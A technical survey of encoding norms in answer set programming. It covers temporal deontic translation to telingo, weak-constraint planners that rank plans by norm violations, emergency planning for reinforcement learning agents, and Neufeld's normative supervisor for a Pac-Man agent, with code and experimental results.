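The solver telingo extends clingo, the ASP solver behind deolingo, with temporal operators over finite traces. Potassco's *telingo Stable*, the solver's own web page, explains that telingo accepts all of clingo's language and changes only how it grounds and solves programs. A DeoTEL norm base can therefore use variables and the other features of ASP once it is in the right form. The translation has these steps:

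1. Replace each complex part of a formula with a new atom, and add rules that make the atom equivalent to the part it replaces. The result consists mainly of rules about literals in the current and next states.
2. Replace O(p) and F(p) with ordinary atoms, such as "p_obligatory" and "p_forbidden".
3. Replace each explicit negation with an ordinary atom, and add a constraint that an atom and its negation never hold together.
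4. Add the weak axiom D as a constraint on every state.

Soldà and colleagues prove that the translated program has an answer set exactly when the original theory has one, and that the translation takes polynomial time. Solving the translated program can be much harder, because deciding whether a theory has an answer set is EXPSPACE-complete in general and PSPACE-complete for a restricted fragment.

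The propagation axiom needs one further change for telingo. According to Cabalar, Kaminski and colleagues, in *telingo = ASP + Time*, the condition of a rule may refer to the present and the past but not to the future. The axiom looks ahead to see whether the next state cancels the repeater. A designer can shift it by one state, so that it looks back at the previous state instead. Norm B then becomes, in simplified form:

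```
#program always.
pending :- holds(positive), holds(quarantine).
obligatory(report) :- pending, holds(negative).
obligatory(report) :- pending, holds(report).

#program dynamic.
pending :- 'pending, not 'holds(negative),
           not 'holds(report), not -pending.
```

The atom "pending" is the repeater. Rules under "always" apply to every state, and rules under "dynamic" apply to every state except the first. An apostrophe before an atom refers to the previous state. The same notation appears in the examples in *Temporal Extension*, a guide to translating structured English into telingo programs. The last rule keeps the duty pending unless the previous state contained a negative test or a report, or the duty is cancelled in the current state.

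If a trace ends before the negative test for an achievement obligation, the program never derives O(report), so the checker finds no violation. This is correct for a log of past behaviour, since the person can still report. But when the trace is a plan of fixed length, an agent can avoid a violation by planning only up to the moment before the deadline. The designer can prevent this by treating the last state as a deadline or by requiring that no obligation is still pending there.

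### Whether an implementation exists

No implementation of DeoTEL seems to have appeared by October 2026. In 2025, Soldà and colleagues planned to build one with telingo. They also hoped to extend to norms the monitoring method of *Progression for Monitoring in Temporal ASP* (2023), which compares a temporal program's traces with observations as they arrive. Cabalar and Moar named a temporal version of deolingo based on DeoTEL as their main next step. TU Wien's list of Soldà's publications up to September 2026 (*Davide Solda*) includes further work on temporal ASP but no such system.

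The deolingo software has an option, "--temporal", that runs a deontic program with telingo. A designer could then combine deontic and temporal operators in one program and write repeaters by hand, as in the example above. That is different from having an implementation that generates the repeater axioms from a norm and has been tested against the definitions of DeoTEL.

Recent work on trained agents still uses the version without time. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) supervise a simulated taxi with deolingo, which evaluates each available action in the current state. One norm requires the taxi to be at the destination whenever it has a passenger. The taxi cannot comply as soon as it picks someone up, so a contrary-to-duty norm requires it to head towards the destination in the meantime. Even a taxi that takes the shortest route therefore violates the first norm in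 every state until it arrives, unless an emergency suspends that norm.

An achievement obligation with a deadline would remove these false violations, but it would not guide the taxi on the way. In DeoTEL, the obligation to be at the destination appears only when the taxi arrives or runs out of time. A supervisor that checks one action at a time would not flag a detour until it was too late to make up for it. To use such a norm for guidance, the agent has to compare whole plans up to the deadline.

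## Choosing the plan that violates least

An answer set solver can generate every plan up to a fixed length, discard those that are impossible or miss the goal, and rank the rest by the norms they violate. The ranking matters in cases like the merchant's, where every route to the market breaks a norm, so a planner that accepted only compliant plans would find none.

### A planner for the merchant

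The program below simplifies the map to three places in a row: the start, a dangerous pass and the market. Bandits attack in the pass, and the merchant has to fight them or unload its goods before moving on.

```
#const n=3.
path(start,pass).  path(pass,market).
action(fight).  action(unload).
action(go(L)) :- path(K,L).
at(start,0).  loaded(0).

% one action per step
{ do(A,T) : action(A) } = 1 :- T=0..n-1.

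% which actions are possible
attacked(T) :- at(pass,T), not settled(T).
:- do(go(L),T), at(K,T), not path(K,L).
:- do(go(L),T), attacked(T).
:- do(fight,T), not attacked(T).
:- do(unload,T), not attacked(T).

% effects
at(L,T+1) :- do(go(L),T).
settled(T+1) :- do(fight,T).
settled(T+1) :- do(unload,T).

% inertia
moved(T) :- do(go(L),T).
at(L,T+1) :- at(L,T), not moved(T), T<n.
loaded(T+1) :- loaded(T), not do(unload,T), T<n.
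settled(T+1) :- settled(T), T<n.

% goal
:- not at(market,n).

% norms
viol(danger,T) :- at(pass,T).
negotiate(T) :- attacked(T), do(unload,T).
viol(negotiate,T) :- attacked(T), not negotiate(T).

% costs
:~ viol(N,T).      [1@2,N,T]
:~ not loaded(n).  [5@1]
```

The merchant acts at times 0, 1 and 2 and must be at the market at time 3. The rule in curly brackets makes the solver choose exactly one action at each step, and the constraints below it remove impossible choices, such as walking on during an attack. The effect rules derive what an action changes in the next state. The inertia rules carry over everything else, so the merchant stays loaded unless it unloads.

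The norms only derive atoms that record violations, without restricting the choice of actions. Weak constraints, which begin with ":~", attach a penalty to those atoms. In "[1@2,N,T]", 1 is the weight and 2 is the priority level. Including N and T makes the solver count violations separately for each norm and time. Without T, any number of states in danger would add the same penalty as one.

Two plans satisfy all the constraints. In both, the merchant walks to the pass, deals with the bandits and walks on to the market:

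| | Fight | Unload |
|---|---|---|
| States in danger | 2 | 2 |
| Failures to negotiate | 1 | 0 |
| **Cost at level 2** | **3** | **2** |
| **Cost at level 1 (lost goods)** | **0** | **5** |
| Cost if everything has the same level | 3 | 7 |

The solver minimises the total at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. It therefore chooses unloading, which has a total of 2 at the highest level against 3 for the alternative, and the value of the goods makes no difference. If the designer puts all the costs on one level, the solver adds them up and the merchant fights.

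A large weight can have the same effect as a separate level. If each violation had a weight of 6, the single sum would be 18 for fighting and 17 for unloading, so the merchant would unload. But if the goods were worth 10 instead of 5, the merchant would again choose to fight. With separate levels, the designer does not have to adjust the weights whenever the plan's length or the prices change.

Violations at the same level are still added up. Suppose the merchant needs two steps to unload, one for wood and one for ore. It then spends three states in danger, which equals the three violations for fighting, so the value of the goods breaks the tie in favour of fighting. The merchant would break the duty to negotiate because negotiating takes longer. The designer can prevent this by moving that duty to level 3.

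### Paradoxes as weak constraints

Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints to represent the obligations themselves. For each action, a common core of rules guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Ordinary constraints then rule out any answer set in which the agent omits an obligatory action or does a forbidden one. A norm is a weak constraint that penalises any answer set without the corresponding obligation. If the agent cannot obey the norm, the remaining answer sets lack that obligation and incur the penalty.

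The core also attaches a small penalty at level 1 to every obligation and prohibition, so that the solver does not derive any without a reason. The norms themselves start at level 2.

The method resolves the conflict between a dinner promise and a child's emergency, which the literature calls Plato's dilemma. Hatschka (2022), in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, gives the full encoding, in which the solver DLV writes "weight:level" instead of "weight@level":

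```
:~ -O(help), Happens(emergency). [1:3]
:~ -O(meet). [1:2]
:- Do(help), Do(meet).
act(help).  act(meet).
Happens(emergency).
```

An answer set with O(help) has a penalty of 0 at level 3 and 1 at level 2. One with O(meet) has a penalty of 1 at level 3, so the only optimal answer set makes helping the child obligatory. With levels, helping the child takes priority however many promises the person has made, so the designer does not need the duplicate obligations that DDL required.

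The drawback is that overridden and violated norms are missing from the answer set. In the dinner case, the answer set contains the statement that meeting the friend is not obligatory, so a rule that requires an apology for breaking an obligation would not apply. The gentle murder case is worse for a checker because, once Smith kills Jones, the answer set contains both the duty to kill gently and the statement that killing is not forbidden. The only trace of the broken ban is a penalty of 1 at level 2, which does not identify the norm. Violation atoms, as in the merchant program, avoid this problem because they leave the norm in force. DDL and DELX also keep both norms.

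### What the choice of weights assumes

Someone has to decide how important each norm is. If one norm always takes priority over another, Hatschka and colleagues give it a higher level. If several lesser norms together can matter as much as a greater one, they put all of these norms on the same level and give each a weight. For example, if keeping three promises is as important as helping, each promise gets weight 1 and helping gets weight 3. The solver then treats keeping the three promises and helping as equally good, and returns both options.

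The designer assigns the levels by drawing a graph with an arrow from each norm to every norm it outranks. Norms without outgoing arrows get level 2. The designer then removes these, gives level 3 to the norms that now have no outgoing arrows, and so on.

This procedure adds rankings the designer didn't choose. Suppose the designer has decided only that helping the child outranks the dinner, and the norm base also contains an unrelated duty to keep a secret. That duty has no outgoing arrow, so it gets level 2, and helping the child outranks it too. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding makes all obligations comparable and that some normative systems may need incomparable solutions.

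Even in a small example, the norms can be ranked in different ways. For the considerate murderer, Hatschka puts the duty to offer the witness a cigarette at level 3 and the bans on killing and on offering cigarettes at level 2, but notes that the whole "mafia code" could also be ranked above general ethics. The solver applies either ranking correctly but gives no reason to prefer one.

### Penalties for agents in a hurry

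*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) attaches penalties to individual norms and lets a planner weigh them against time. It writes the norms in the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Gelfond and Lobo designed for agents in changing environments. An AOPL rule permits or prohibits an action, or obliges the agent to perform it or refrain from it. As in DDL, rules are strict or defeasible, and the designer can rank defeasible rules against each other.

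The extension adds statements such as "penalty(r6(L),3)", which charges three points whenever rule 6 applies at location L and the agent breaks it. A program translates the rules and penalties into ASP. The planner then derives a penalty in three cases:

- The agent does something that the norms do not permit.
- It fails to do something obligatory.
- It does something that it is obliged not to do.

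The agent's controller chooses between two modes. In non-emergency mode, the planner minimises penalties first (level 2) and then time (level 1). In emergency mode, it minimises time first and then penalties. The designer can also assign a high penalty, such as 50 points, to breaking rules that protect people, and add an ordinary constraint that excludes every plan with such a penalty.

The first test domain, from earlier work by Harders and Inclezan, has nine rooms with locked and one-way doors. The agent has to reach a certain room but may encounter fire or contamination on the way. The second is a simplified town with 14 locations, speed limits, traffic lights, "Do not enter" signs, pedestrians and a school bus. The penalty for speeding is one to three points, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit.

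On one trip through the town, the two modes produce very different plans:

| | Emergency | Non-emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Route | through a "Do not enter" street | around it, with a stop for the school bus |
| Penalty | 15 points | 0 points |
| Time | 30 units | 67 units |

In the emergency plan, the car drives at 45 mph on two roads with a limit of 15 mph, and at 85 mph on the other two. Under the stated time units, driving at 85 mph throughout would have taken only 20 units, so the encoding presumably restricts speeds on the slower roads.

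Tummala and Inclezan compare their planner with Harders and Inclezan's, which minimises the number of steps and does not distinguish serious violations from minor ones. In its "risky" mode, the older planner drives past crossing pedestrians. In its "normal" mode, it may choose 5 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, because speed does not affect the number of steps. The new planner stops for pedestrians even in an emergency, and stays close to the speed limit when there is no hurry.

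These are real improvements, but the evidence for them consists of example plans, and the systematic results cover only solving times and plan lengths. One example shows the limits of the safety constraint. The speed limit on the first road is 25 mph, and pedestrians are crossing at the far end. In the emergency plan, the agent drives down this road at 85 mph, stops, and continues at 45. The plan satisfies the constraint because the high penalty applies only to failing to stop for people, not to approaching them at high speed.

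Solving times on a laptop, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Domain | New planner | Older planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 0.15–0.42 s | 2.3–3.4 s |
| Traffic, six possible speeds, 10 scenarios | 3.6–5.5 s | 0.6–1.8 s |
| Traffic, eleven possible speeds, 3 scenarios | 12.6–18.6 s | 0.6–1.2 s |
| Traffic, six speeds, improved version | 2.6–3.4 s | – |
| Traffic, eleven speeds, improved version | 4.5–6.0 s | – |

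The traffic domain takes longer because the planner has to choose a speed for every road. The improved version ignores norms about actions the car cannot physically carry out at that moment, such as stopping at a place where it is not. Planning still takes several seconds, which is acceptable for a trip but too slow for reacting to a pedestrian.

The framework also depends on the norm base being unambiguous. If two defeasible rules conflict and neither outranks the other, the same state has more than one answer set, and the planner is no longer guaranteed to find the best plan. The framework does not cover norms with deadlines either.

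### Emergency plans for a trained agent

Both frameworks described so far start without a trained agent. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) starts with an agent that has already learned a policy and adds norms that were not part of its training. Retraining would take time, so ASP supplies plans until a new policy is ready.

When someone notices at time t that the agent is breaking a norm, the planner looks for a replacement policy, a "policy fix", that minimises violations from that point on. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter assume that this first violation has already happened. They run the planner from the start of each test, usually at every step, so it does not wait for the policy to propose a forbidden action.

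The objective considers the worst case. For a norm Φ, the planner looks for a policy π″ with the smallest value of

max over σ of Σ p(Φ, sₜ′, t′), summed over all t′ > t

Here σ ranges over everything that could happen if the agent follows π″, and p is the penalty for violating Φ in the state at time t′. If several policies have the same worst case, the planner chooses the one closest to the agent's learned preferences. This requires a learning method that ranks all actions in a state, such as Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action.

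A second version maximises expected reward minus the worst-case penalty, so the agent may accept a violation if the reward is large enough. Adam and Eiter use this version in their experiments because the agent could otherwise get stuck when no fully compliant plan exists. They also limit every plan to k steps.

### Planning against an unpredictable environment

The running example is Gardener, a game in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a target and kills any plant or frog it steps on. The new norm forbids killing. Plants stay where they are, so an ordinary ASP planner can avoid them. But frogs move at random, so an ordinary constraint would accept any plan in which the frog might move out of the way.

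Adam and Eiter's planner uses a technique called saturation, which accepts a plan only if no possible sequence of frog moves leads to a death. If no plan passes, another set of rules lets the planner mark steps as "bad" and minimise their number. A step counts as bad if a violation is possible, however unlikely.

Three optimisations make this fast enough for use during a game:

- **Multi-shot solving:** The solver instantiates the rules once, at the start, and afterwards only changes the facts that describe the current state.
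- **Splitting coordinates:** Separate atoms for row and column reduce the number of rule instances. On a 100×100 grid, a rule that compares the columns of the agent and the frog shrinks from 100 million instances per time step to 10,000.
- **Windowing:** The planner considers only cells within a radius r of the agent, so the time per step hardly depends on the size of the grid.

The other environments are Pac-Man, with a ban on eating ghosts, and a network router that decides which data to keep in its cache. These are some of the results:

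| Environment | Violations, policy alone | Plan settings | Violations with plans | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener, plants only | 11.2 plants | r=5, k=1 | 6.0 plants | 0.27 s |
| | | r=5, k=6 | 2.7 plants | 0.41 s |
| Gardener with frogs | 4.00 plants, 2.80 frogs | r=3, k=4 | 0.96 plants, 0.78 frogs | 0.47 s |
| | | r=5, k=6 | 1.02 plants, 0.66 frogs | 6.5 s |
| Pac-Man, large maze | 2.28 ghosts | r=5, k=6 | 0.03 ghosts | at most 0.054 s |

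Both Gardener rows use a 100×100 grid. Planning one step ahead, which Adam and Eiter say amounts to checking each action separately, prevents almost half of the plant deaths. Planning six steps ahead prevents more than half of the rest, but only if the agent can see far enough. With a radius of 3, extending the horizon from four steps to six doesn't improve results on the plant-only grid.

The largest settings are hard to justify with frogs. They take about 14 times as long per step as r=3 and k=4, and almost 55 seconds to start, yet they save few frogs and no plants. Carrying out two steps of each plan before computing the next roughly halves the average time, and the numbers of deaths are similar.

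In Pac-Man, the ban on eating ghosts lowers the average score from 2,581 to 2,212, because eating a ghost earns 200 points. But the share of games won rises from 81% to 88%, so the planner seems to help Pac-Man survive as well as comply with the ban.

The router has to remove low-priority news from its cache after 10 time steps and keep government content for at least 20. With three-step plans, violations of the first rule fell from 2,352 to 128 in the busiest of five scenarios, and violations of the second fell from 99 to 0. The cache could answer 7 requests instead of 10 in that scenario, but the number stayed the same or rose in the others. In another scenario, violations of the second rule fell only from 95 to 88, because high-priority content filled the cache and the router had to remove some of it.

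### When the planner's model is wrong

In the Gardener experiments, the planner knows how frogs can move. *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions* (Schmitt, 2025) instead tests planning with a deliberately incomplete model. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. In Schmitt's version, the agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. A second figure, the traverser, follows a fixed path. The planner assumes that the agent never slips and the traverser stands still.

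Each norm has a level, with reaching the goal at level 4 and staying off the traverser's tile at level 2. A contrary-to-duty norm at level 3 requires an agent that does share the tile to keep moving straight ahead. Schmitt uses the temporal solver telingo and compares several ways of ranking plans. One treats the levels as priorities, so violations at level 2 and above take priority over rewards. Another multiplies each violation by its level and subtracts the result from the rewards.

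The second method converts the ranking of norms into point penalties. In the planner's internal rewards, a present on the ice earns 30 points and each violation of a level-4 norm loses 4, so collecting one present compensates for seven such violations. If the planner used priorities instead, no number of presents would compensate for a single violation.

Planning during training helped the agent learn faster. The agent learned fixed norms, but norms about the traverser were much harder because the planner could not predict the traverser's movements.

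Schmitt also adapted Adam and Eiter's method to repair policies. This version follows the policy's own choices a few steps ahead and calls the planner only if it finds a violation. The repairs made nearly all policies worse. Schmitt explains that with many norms in force, the policy almost always violates at least one, so the planner keeps overriding what the agent has learned. The plans are also too cautious in some places and fail to avoid the traverser in others. Schmitt suggests checking only the critical norms for violations, but considering all norms when planning the correction.

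The contrast with Adam and Eiter's results suggests that the benefit of emergency planning depends heavily on the model, although the comparison is not controlled because the environments and norms also differ. Training adapts a policy to the slippery ice, and a planner whose model treats the ice as not slippery discards that adaptation and plans from a false assumption.

### Norms that should not have a price

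Adding up penalties implies that enough violations of one norm can outweigh a violation of another. In the traffic domain, failing to stop for pedestrians carries a penalty of 50 points and serious speeding a penalty of 3. Without the safety constraint, a planner that only minimises total points would drive past the pedestrians once to avoid seventeen serious speeding violations. Many people would say that this misrepresents the norm, because avoiding 51 points of speeding penalties does not justify failing to stop for pedestrians.

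An ordinary constraint removes the exchange rate but leaves the planner without a plan if every option endangers someone. For such cases, Tummala and Inclezan propose using a weak constraint instead, at level 3, above time and the other penalties. The planner then endangers people only if it has no alternative, and no amount of speeding or delay can outweigh the danger. Priority levels thus answer the objection for trade-offs between different levels.

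Within a single priority level, the solver chooses a plan with one lie now if it avoids two lies later. Someone who thinks the norm against lying applies to each act separately would reject this reasoning. A designer could give earlier steps higher priority levels, so that the agent never lies now to avoid lying later. But the planner would then lose the benefit of looking ahead, and could end up in a normative deadlock because it avoided a minor violation at the start.

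Levels can also be too rigid. In emergency mode, time has priority over ordinary penalties, so the planner accepts any number of penalty points to save one unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan mention an alternative that sets a maximum travel time and minimises penalties within it, which fits many real emergencies better.

A similar effect may have appeared in Pac-Man. When Hatschka and colleagues used their encoding to forbid eating the blue ghost, Pac-Man ate it in about 0.1% of games, compared with 1% under an earlier check based on DDL. But it won only 90.6% of games instead of 94%. They think this is probably because it would lose a game rather than eat the ghost, which is the right behaviour only if the norm is absolute and not just important.

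Finally, levels impose a ranking on norms that may not have one. If two duties conflict and neither is more important, giving them equal weights at the same level at least makes the solver return both options. But equal weights also imply that two minor breaches of one duty are worse than one breach of the other, which is a stronger claim than saying that the duties are incomparable. A planner can avoid this claim by listing each plan's violations and letting a person choose, if there is time to ask.

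## Supervising a trained agent at run time

A normative supervisor checks the actions that a trained agent could take next, removes those that break a norm, and lets the agent's policy choose among the rest. It checks only the next action, whereas a planner compares whole sequences of actions. Because the norms are kept outside the policy, a designer can change them without retraining the agent. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, which used SPINdle as its reasoner. Neufeld later named the method online compliance checking.

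The test case is the game Pac-Man. Pac-Man wins by eating all 97 food pellets in a maze where two ghosts wander at random. It normally loses if it collides with a ghost, but after it eats either of the two power pellets, the ghosts are "scared" for a while and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm base forbids eating ghosts.

### One step of supervision

The supervisor sits between the part of the agent that identifies the current state and the policy that picks an action. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, a scared ghost is two cells to the north at column 2, row 5, and Pac-Man can go north, go south or stop. One step then runs as follows:

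1. A translator turns the state into facts: "pacman_2_3", "ghost_2_5" and "scared".
2. A second translator turns the norms into DDL rules. The ban becomes "⇒O ¬eat". The translator also generates the rules that matter in this state, including "pacman_2_3, ghost_2_5 →C north_range" and "scared, north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬north".
3. SPINdle derives a prohibition on eating the ghost and, because the ghost is in range to the north, a prohibition on going north.
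4. A procedure called ParseCompliant removes "north" from the list of actions. If SPINdle had derived an obligation to take one particular action, the procedure would have kept only that action.
5. The policy takes the remaining action with the highest learned value. If it values north at 300, south at 120 and stopping at 110, Pac-Man goes south.

The ghost counts as in range because it could move into the cell that Pac-Man is about to enter. Neufeld and colleagues treat any action that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as a violation. This rules out some moves that would have been harmless, but the supervisor does not need to predict how the ghosts will move.

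The last rule in step 2 is a strategy rule, which this version of the supervisor needs because it uses the explicit-prohibition test.

### When every action breaks a norm

In a normative deadlock, ParseCompliant returns an empty list and a second procedure, LesserEvil, takes over. It tests each action by adding the assumption that the action is obligatory and running SPINdle again. This assumption defeats every rule that forbids the action. LesserEvil reads SPINdle's log and computes a score:

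score = number of applied rules − number of defeated rules

The policy chooses only among the highest-scoring actions, using their learned values. Neufeld later describes this filtering more simply as keeping the actions that conflict with the fewest applicable rules.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the Indian philosopher Kumārila, who wrote in the 7th century about conflicts between commands in the Vedas. His principle is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

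LesserEvil was also tested on a contrary-to-duty norm that requires Pac-Man to be standing still if it eats a ghost. In one recorded state, a scared ghost is directly to the east and another is around the corner to the north-west, so no action complies with the ban on eating ghosts. When the contrary-to-duty norm is added to the norm base, LesserEvil recommends only stopping, because going west or east would break both norms.

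The encoding behind this result is awkward because LesserEvil assumes that an action is obligatory, not that the agent takes it. The designers therefore had to add rules such as "if going north is obligatory, eating the ghost is obligatory" and rank them above the ban on eating ghosts. The recommendation is correct, but its derivation includes an obligation to eat the ghost, which would confuse anyone who read the derivation as an explanation.

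Counting the rules an action conflicts with also ignores how likely a violation is. Suppose Pac-Man stands between two scared ghosts. Under the rules as printed, standing still conflicts with two rules, one for each ghost, while walking into a ghost conflicts with only one. LesserEvil would therefore select walking into a ghost, even though both ghosts might move away if Pac-Man waited.

### The Pac-Man experiments

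Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies without any norms. The "hungry" policy distinguishes scared ghosts from dangerous ones and learns to eat the scared ones. The "safe" policy does not distinguish them and learns to avoid all ghosts. The 2021 paper reports six tests of 100 games each, and the 2022 paper repeats and extends them with 1,000 games per test after 250 games of training. These are the main results from 2022:

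| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| none | safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| eat no ghosts | hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| eat no ghosts | safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| eat no blue ghosts | hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |

Under supervision, the hungry policy ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 1,740 without supervision. It won just as often, but its score fell because it earned fewer points for ghosts. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. In the 100-game test of 2021, the supervised policy ate no ghosts.

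Without any supervisor, the safe policy ate only about 67 ghosts in 1,000 games and scored almost exactly as much as the supervised hungry policy. For a single blanket ban, a designer could therefore get most of the benefit by training the agent to avoid ghosts. The supervisor is more useful when the norms are more specific or change after training. Under the ban on eating blue ghosts, for example, the supervised hungry policy still ate orange ones and scored higher than either policy did under the full ban.

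Two further norm bases added permissions that depend on past violations. Under "all or nothing", Pac-Man may eat any ghost once it has eaten one. Under "switch", it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour. The supervisor stores the first violation as a fact for the rest of the game, so code outside the logic again keeps track of history.

| Norm base | Violations in 1,000 games | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
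|---|---|---|
| all or nothing | 55 | 97 |
| switch | 57 | 68 |

The number of ghosts eaten no longer measures compliance here, because Pac-Man was permitted to eat many of them. There were more violations than under the plain ban, and Neufeld and colleagues think this is because the points Pac-Man collected for permitted ghosts affected what it learned. This is plausible, but the plain ban was violated at most 43 times, and chance alone could produce a difference of about a dozen.

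### Comparison with policy orchestration

The vegan version of the game comes from Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. Their agent has no written norm and learns from examples in which Pac-Man avoids eating ghosts. The method has three parts:

- Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning then turns this function into a "constraint policy".
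- A second policy learns to maximise the normal game score.
- An orchestrator learns which of the two policies should choose the next action.

A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the orchestrator gives the inferred constraint relative to the game score. With λ up to 0.215, the agent ate many ghosts, and from 0.22 upwards it ate almost none. At moderate values, the orchestrator learned to use the score-maximising policy while no ghost was scared and to switch to the constraint policy as soon as one was.

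Neufeld and colleagues compare their results with earlier work that reported an average of 0.03 ghosts eaten per game and a score of 1,268.5. Their supervised agent ate 0.02 ghosts per game with the safe policy and 0.043 with the hungry one, and scored slightly lower with both. But the earlier figures are for the constraint policy playing alone, not the orchestrated agent, and they come from 100 games, so 0.03 means three ghosts. The comparison shows that the supervisor and the constraint policy both prevent almost all violations of one simple ban, but not whether the supervisor performs better than orchestration.

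The methods also need different inputs. Orchestration could help where people can demonstrate acceptable behaviour but cannot write it down as rules. The experiment does not test this, because Noothigattu and colleagues had already specified the norm as a penalty. They generated their 100 examples with an agent trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost, and made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error.

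With orchestration, an observer can see which policy is in control at each step, but this does not explain why the constraint policy rejects a particular action. The supervisor can identify the rule that excludes an action. A designer can add an exception to the supervisor by adding another rule, whereas orchestration would require new examples and more training.

### Where violations still occurred

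Neufeld and colleagues found three situations in which a supervised Pac-Man ate a ghost against the norms:

- **Between two ghosts:** Pac-Man is in a corridor or a corner with two exits, and there is a scared ghost on each side. This accounts for the vast majority of cases in the vegan game.
- **In a dead end:** A scared ghost blocks the only exit. This happened once in 2,000 games.
- **At a power pellet:** Pac-Man and a dangerous ghost enter the pellet's cell at the same moment. The game makes the ghost scared before it resolves the collision, so Pac-Man eats it.

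The first two are normative deadlocks. The 2022 paper offers a proof that they are the only deadlocks in the vegan game. Its main argument, that two ghosts cannot block three or more exits, assumes that each ghost blocks only one. But under the range rule described above, a ghost on a diagonal cell is in range of two neighbouring exits, so a deadlock at a junction seems possible wherever the maze is open enough.

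The power pellet case is a different kind of failure. Pac-Man had a harmless alternative, but the supervisor did not remove the harmful action because the ghost was not yet scared at the time of the check, and no rule described what eating the pellet would do to a ghost in the same cell. The supervisor therefore classed the action as compliant, although it led to the outcome the norm was meant to prevent.

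Neufeld and colleagues responded by adding a norm against entering the places where Pac-Man could get into trouble while a ghost was nearby. They tested it in the "vegetarian" game, where only blue ghosts are off limits. In 100 games, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one to zero. In later tests of 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate none with or without the extra norm, probably because longer training had already made it avoid these places. The tests therefore do not show whether the extra norm prevents violations.

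### A policy that does not plan for the norms

The main weakness of the method is that the agent learned its action values without the supervisor. Each value estimates the total reward the agent can expect from an action if it chooses freely afterwards. Under supervision it cannot choose freely, so it overestimates the value of actions that lead to states where the supervisor will intervene.

Neufeld illustrates this with a self-driving car whose planned route includes a private road that it is not allowed to use. The supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches that road, forcing it to turn round and find another route, which takes longer than a route planned with the ban in mind. If the street leading to the private road is one-way, the car must break a rule, either by entering the private road or by driving back the wrong way. It could have avoided this by turning off earlier.

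Two of the Pac-Man norm bases show how much performance this can cost. Both keep the ban on eating ghosts and add a norm meant to prevent ghosts from becoming scared in the first place:

| Additional norm | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not enter the cells with power pellets. | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Do not enter the regions around the power pellets. | 0% | −175 | 0 |

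The second result was inevitable, because those regions contain food pellets that Pac-Man must eat to win. The first norm base was compatible with winning, because Pac-Man can win without eating a power pellet. Part of the problem is that the off-limits cells act as new dead ends where ghosts can trap Pac-Man. The policy also still ranks the route through a power pellet highest. When the supervisor removes that move, the next best action may be to stop. The same thing can happen in the next state, so Pac-Man can stand still until a ghost catches it.

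Supervision did not reduce the win rate under the plain ban, presumably because that ban rarely blocks the way to food. However, Neufeld reports that on a smaller board both the win rate and the average score fell sharply under supervision. The loss in performance therefore depends on how often the norms interfere with the routes the policy would otherwise take, and a designer cannot determine this from the norms alone.

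Norms against entering dangerous places can supply some of the missing foresight, but someone has to identify those places first. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that designing such rules may not always be possible and suggest a separate planning mechanism. Adam and Eiter's emergency plans are one example. Another approach, shielding, computes before the agent starts which actions to block so that it never enters an unsafe state. Researchers usually write a shield's safety conditions in linear temporal logic. According to Neufeld and colleagues, this logic cannot make one obligation depend on the violation of another. They preferred to check the agent's behaviour at run time so that the norms could change while it was operating.

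### From violation reports to explanations

When the supervisor detects a deadlock, it saves a time-stamped violation report. The report contains the supervisor's data on the state, the norms in force, the possible actions, and the actions that LesserEvil recommended. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to find the situations in which Pac-Man got trapped. The reports don't explain why each action was a violation, so a reader has to work that out from the rules.

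The Normative Narrator, which Neufeld and van Berkel presented in July 2026, automates more of this work. It replaces SPINdle with deolingo, the solver for DELX. For each available action, deolingo computes an answer set from the facts that would hold if the agent took that action. The narrator then counts the unfulfilled obligations and violated prohibitions, and forwards the actions with the lowest total. These are the compliant actions if the total is zero and the lesser evils otherwise, so one calculation replaces both ParseCompliant and LesserEvil.

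If several actions tie and each violates at least one norm, the narrator can compare the values behind the norms. The designer assigns each norm a value, such as safety or duty, and ranks the values. A second logic program then rejects actions that sacrifice a more important value for a less important one.

#### How a derivation becomes a sentence

The explanations rely on xclingo, deolingo's companion tool, and on the sentences that the designer attaches to the rules. In the taxi example, two rules with their sentences could look like this:

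```
%!trace_rule {"There is a hurricane, so this is an emergency."}
emergency :- hurricane.

%!trace_rule {"In an emergency, the taxi must be in a safe place."}
&obligatory{atSafety} :- emergency.
```

Suppose the answer set contains the obligation to be in a safe place. To explain it, xclingo finds the rule that derived it and prints that rule's sentence. The rule's condition is "emergency", so xclingo then finds the rule that derived "emergency" and prints its sentence indented one level further. A sentence can contain a placeholder, which xclingo fills with a value from the rule, such as the name of an action.

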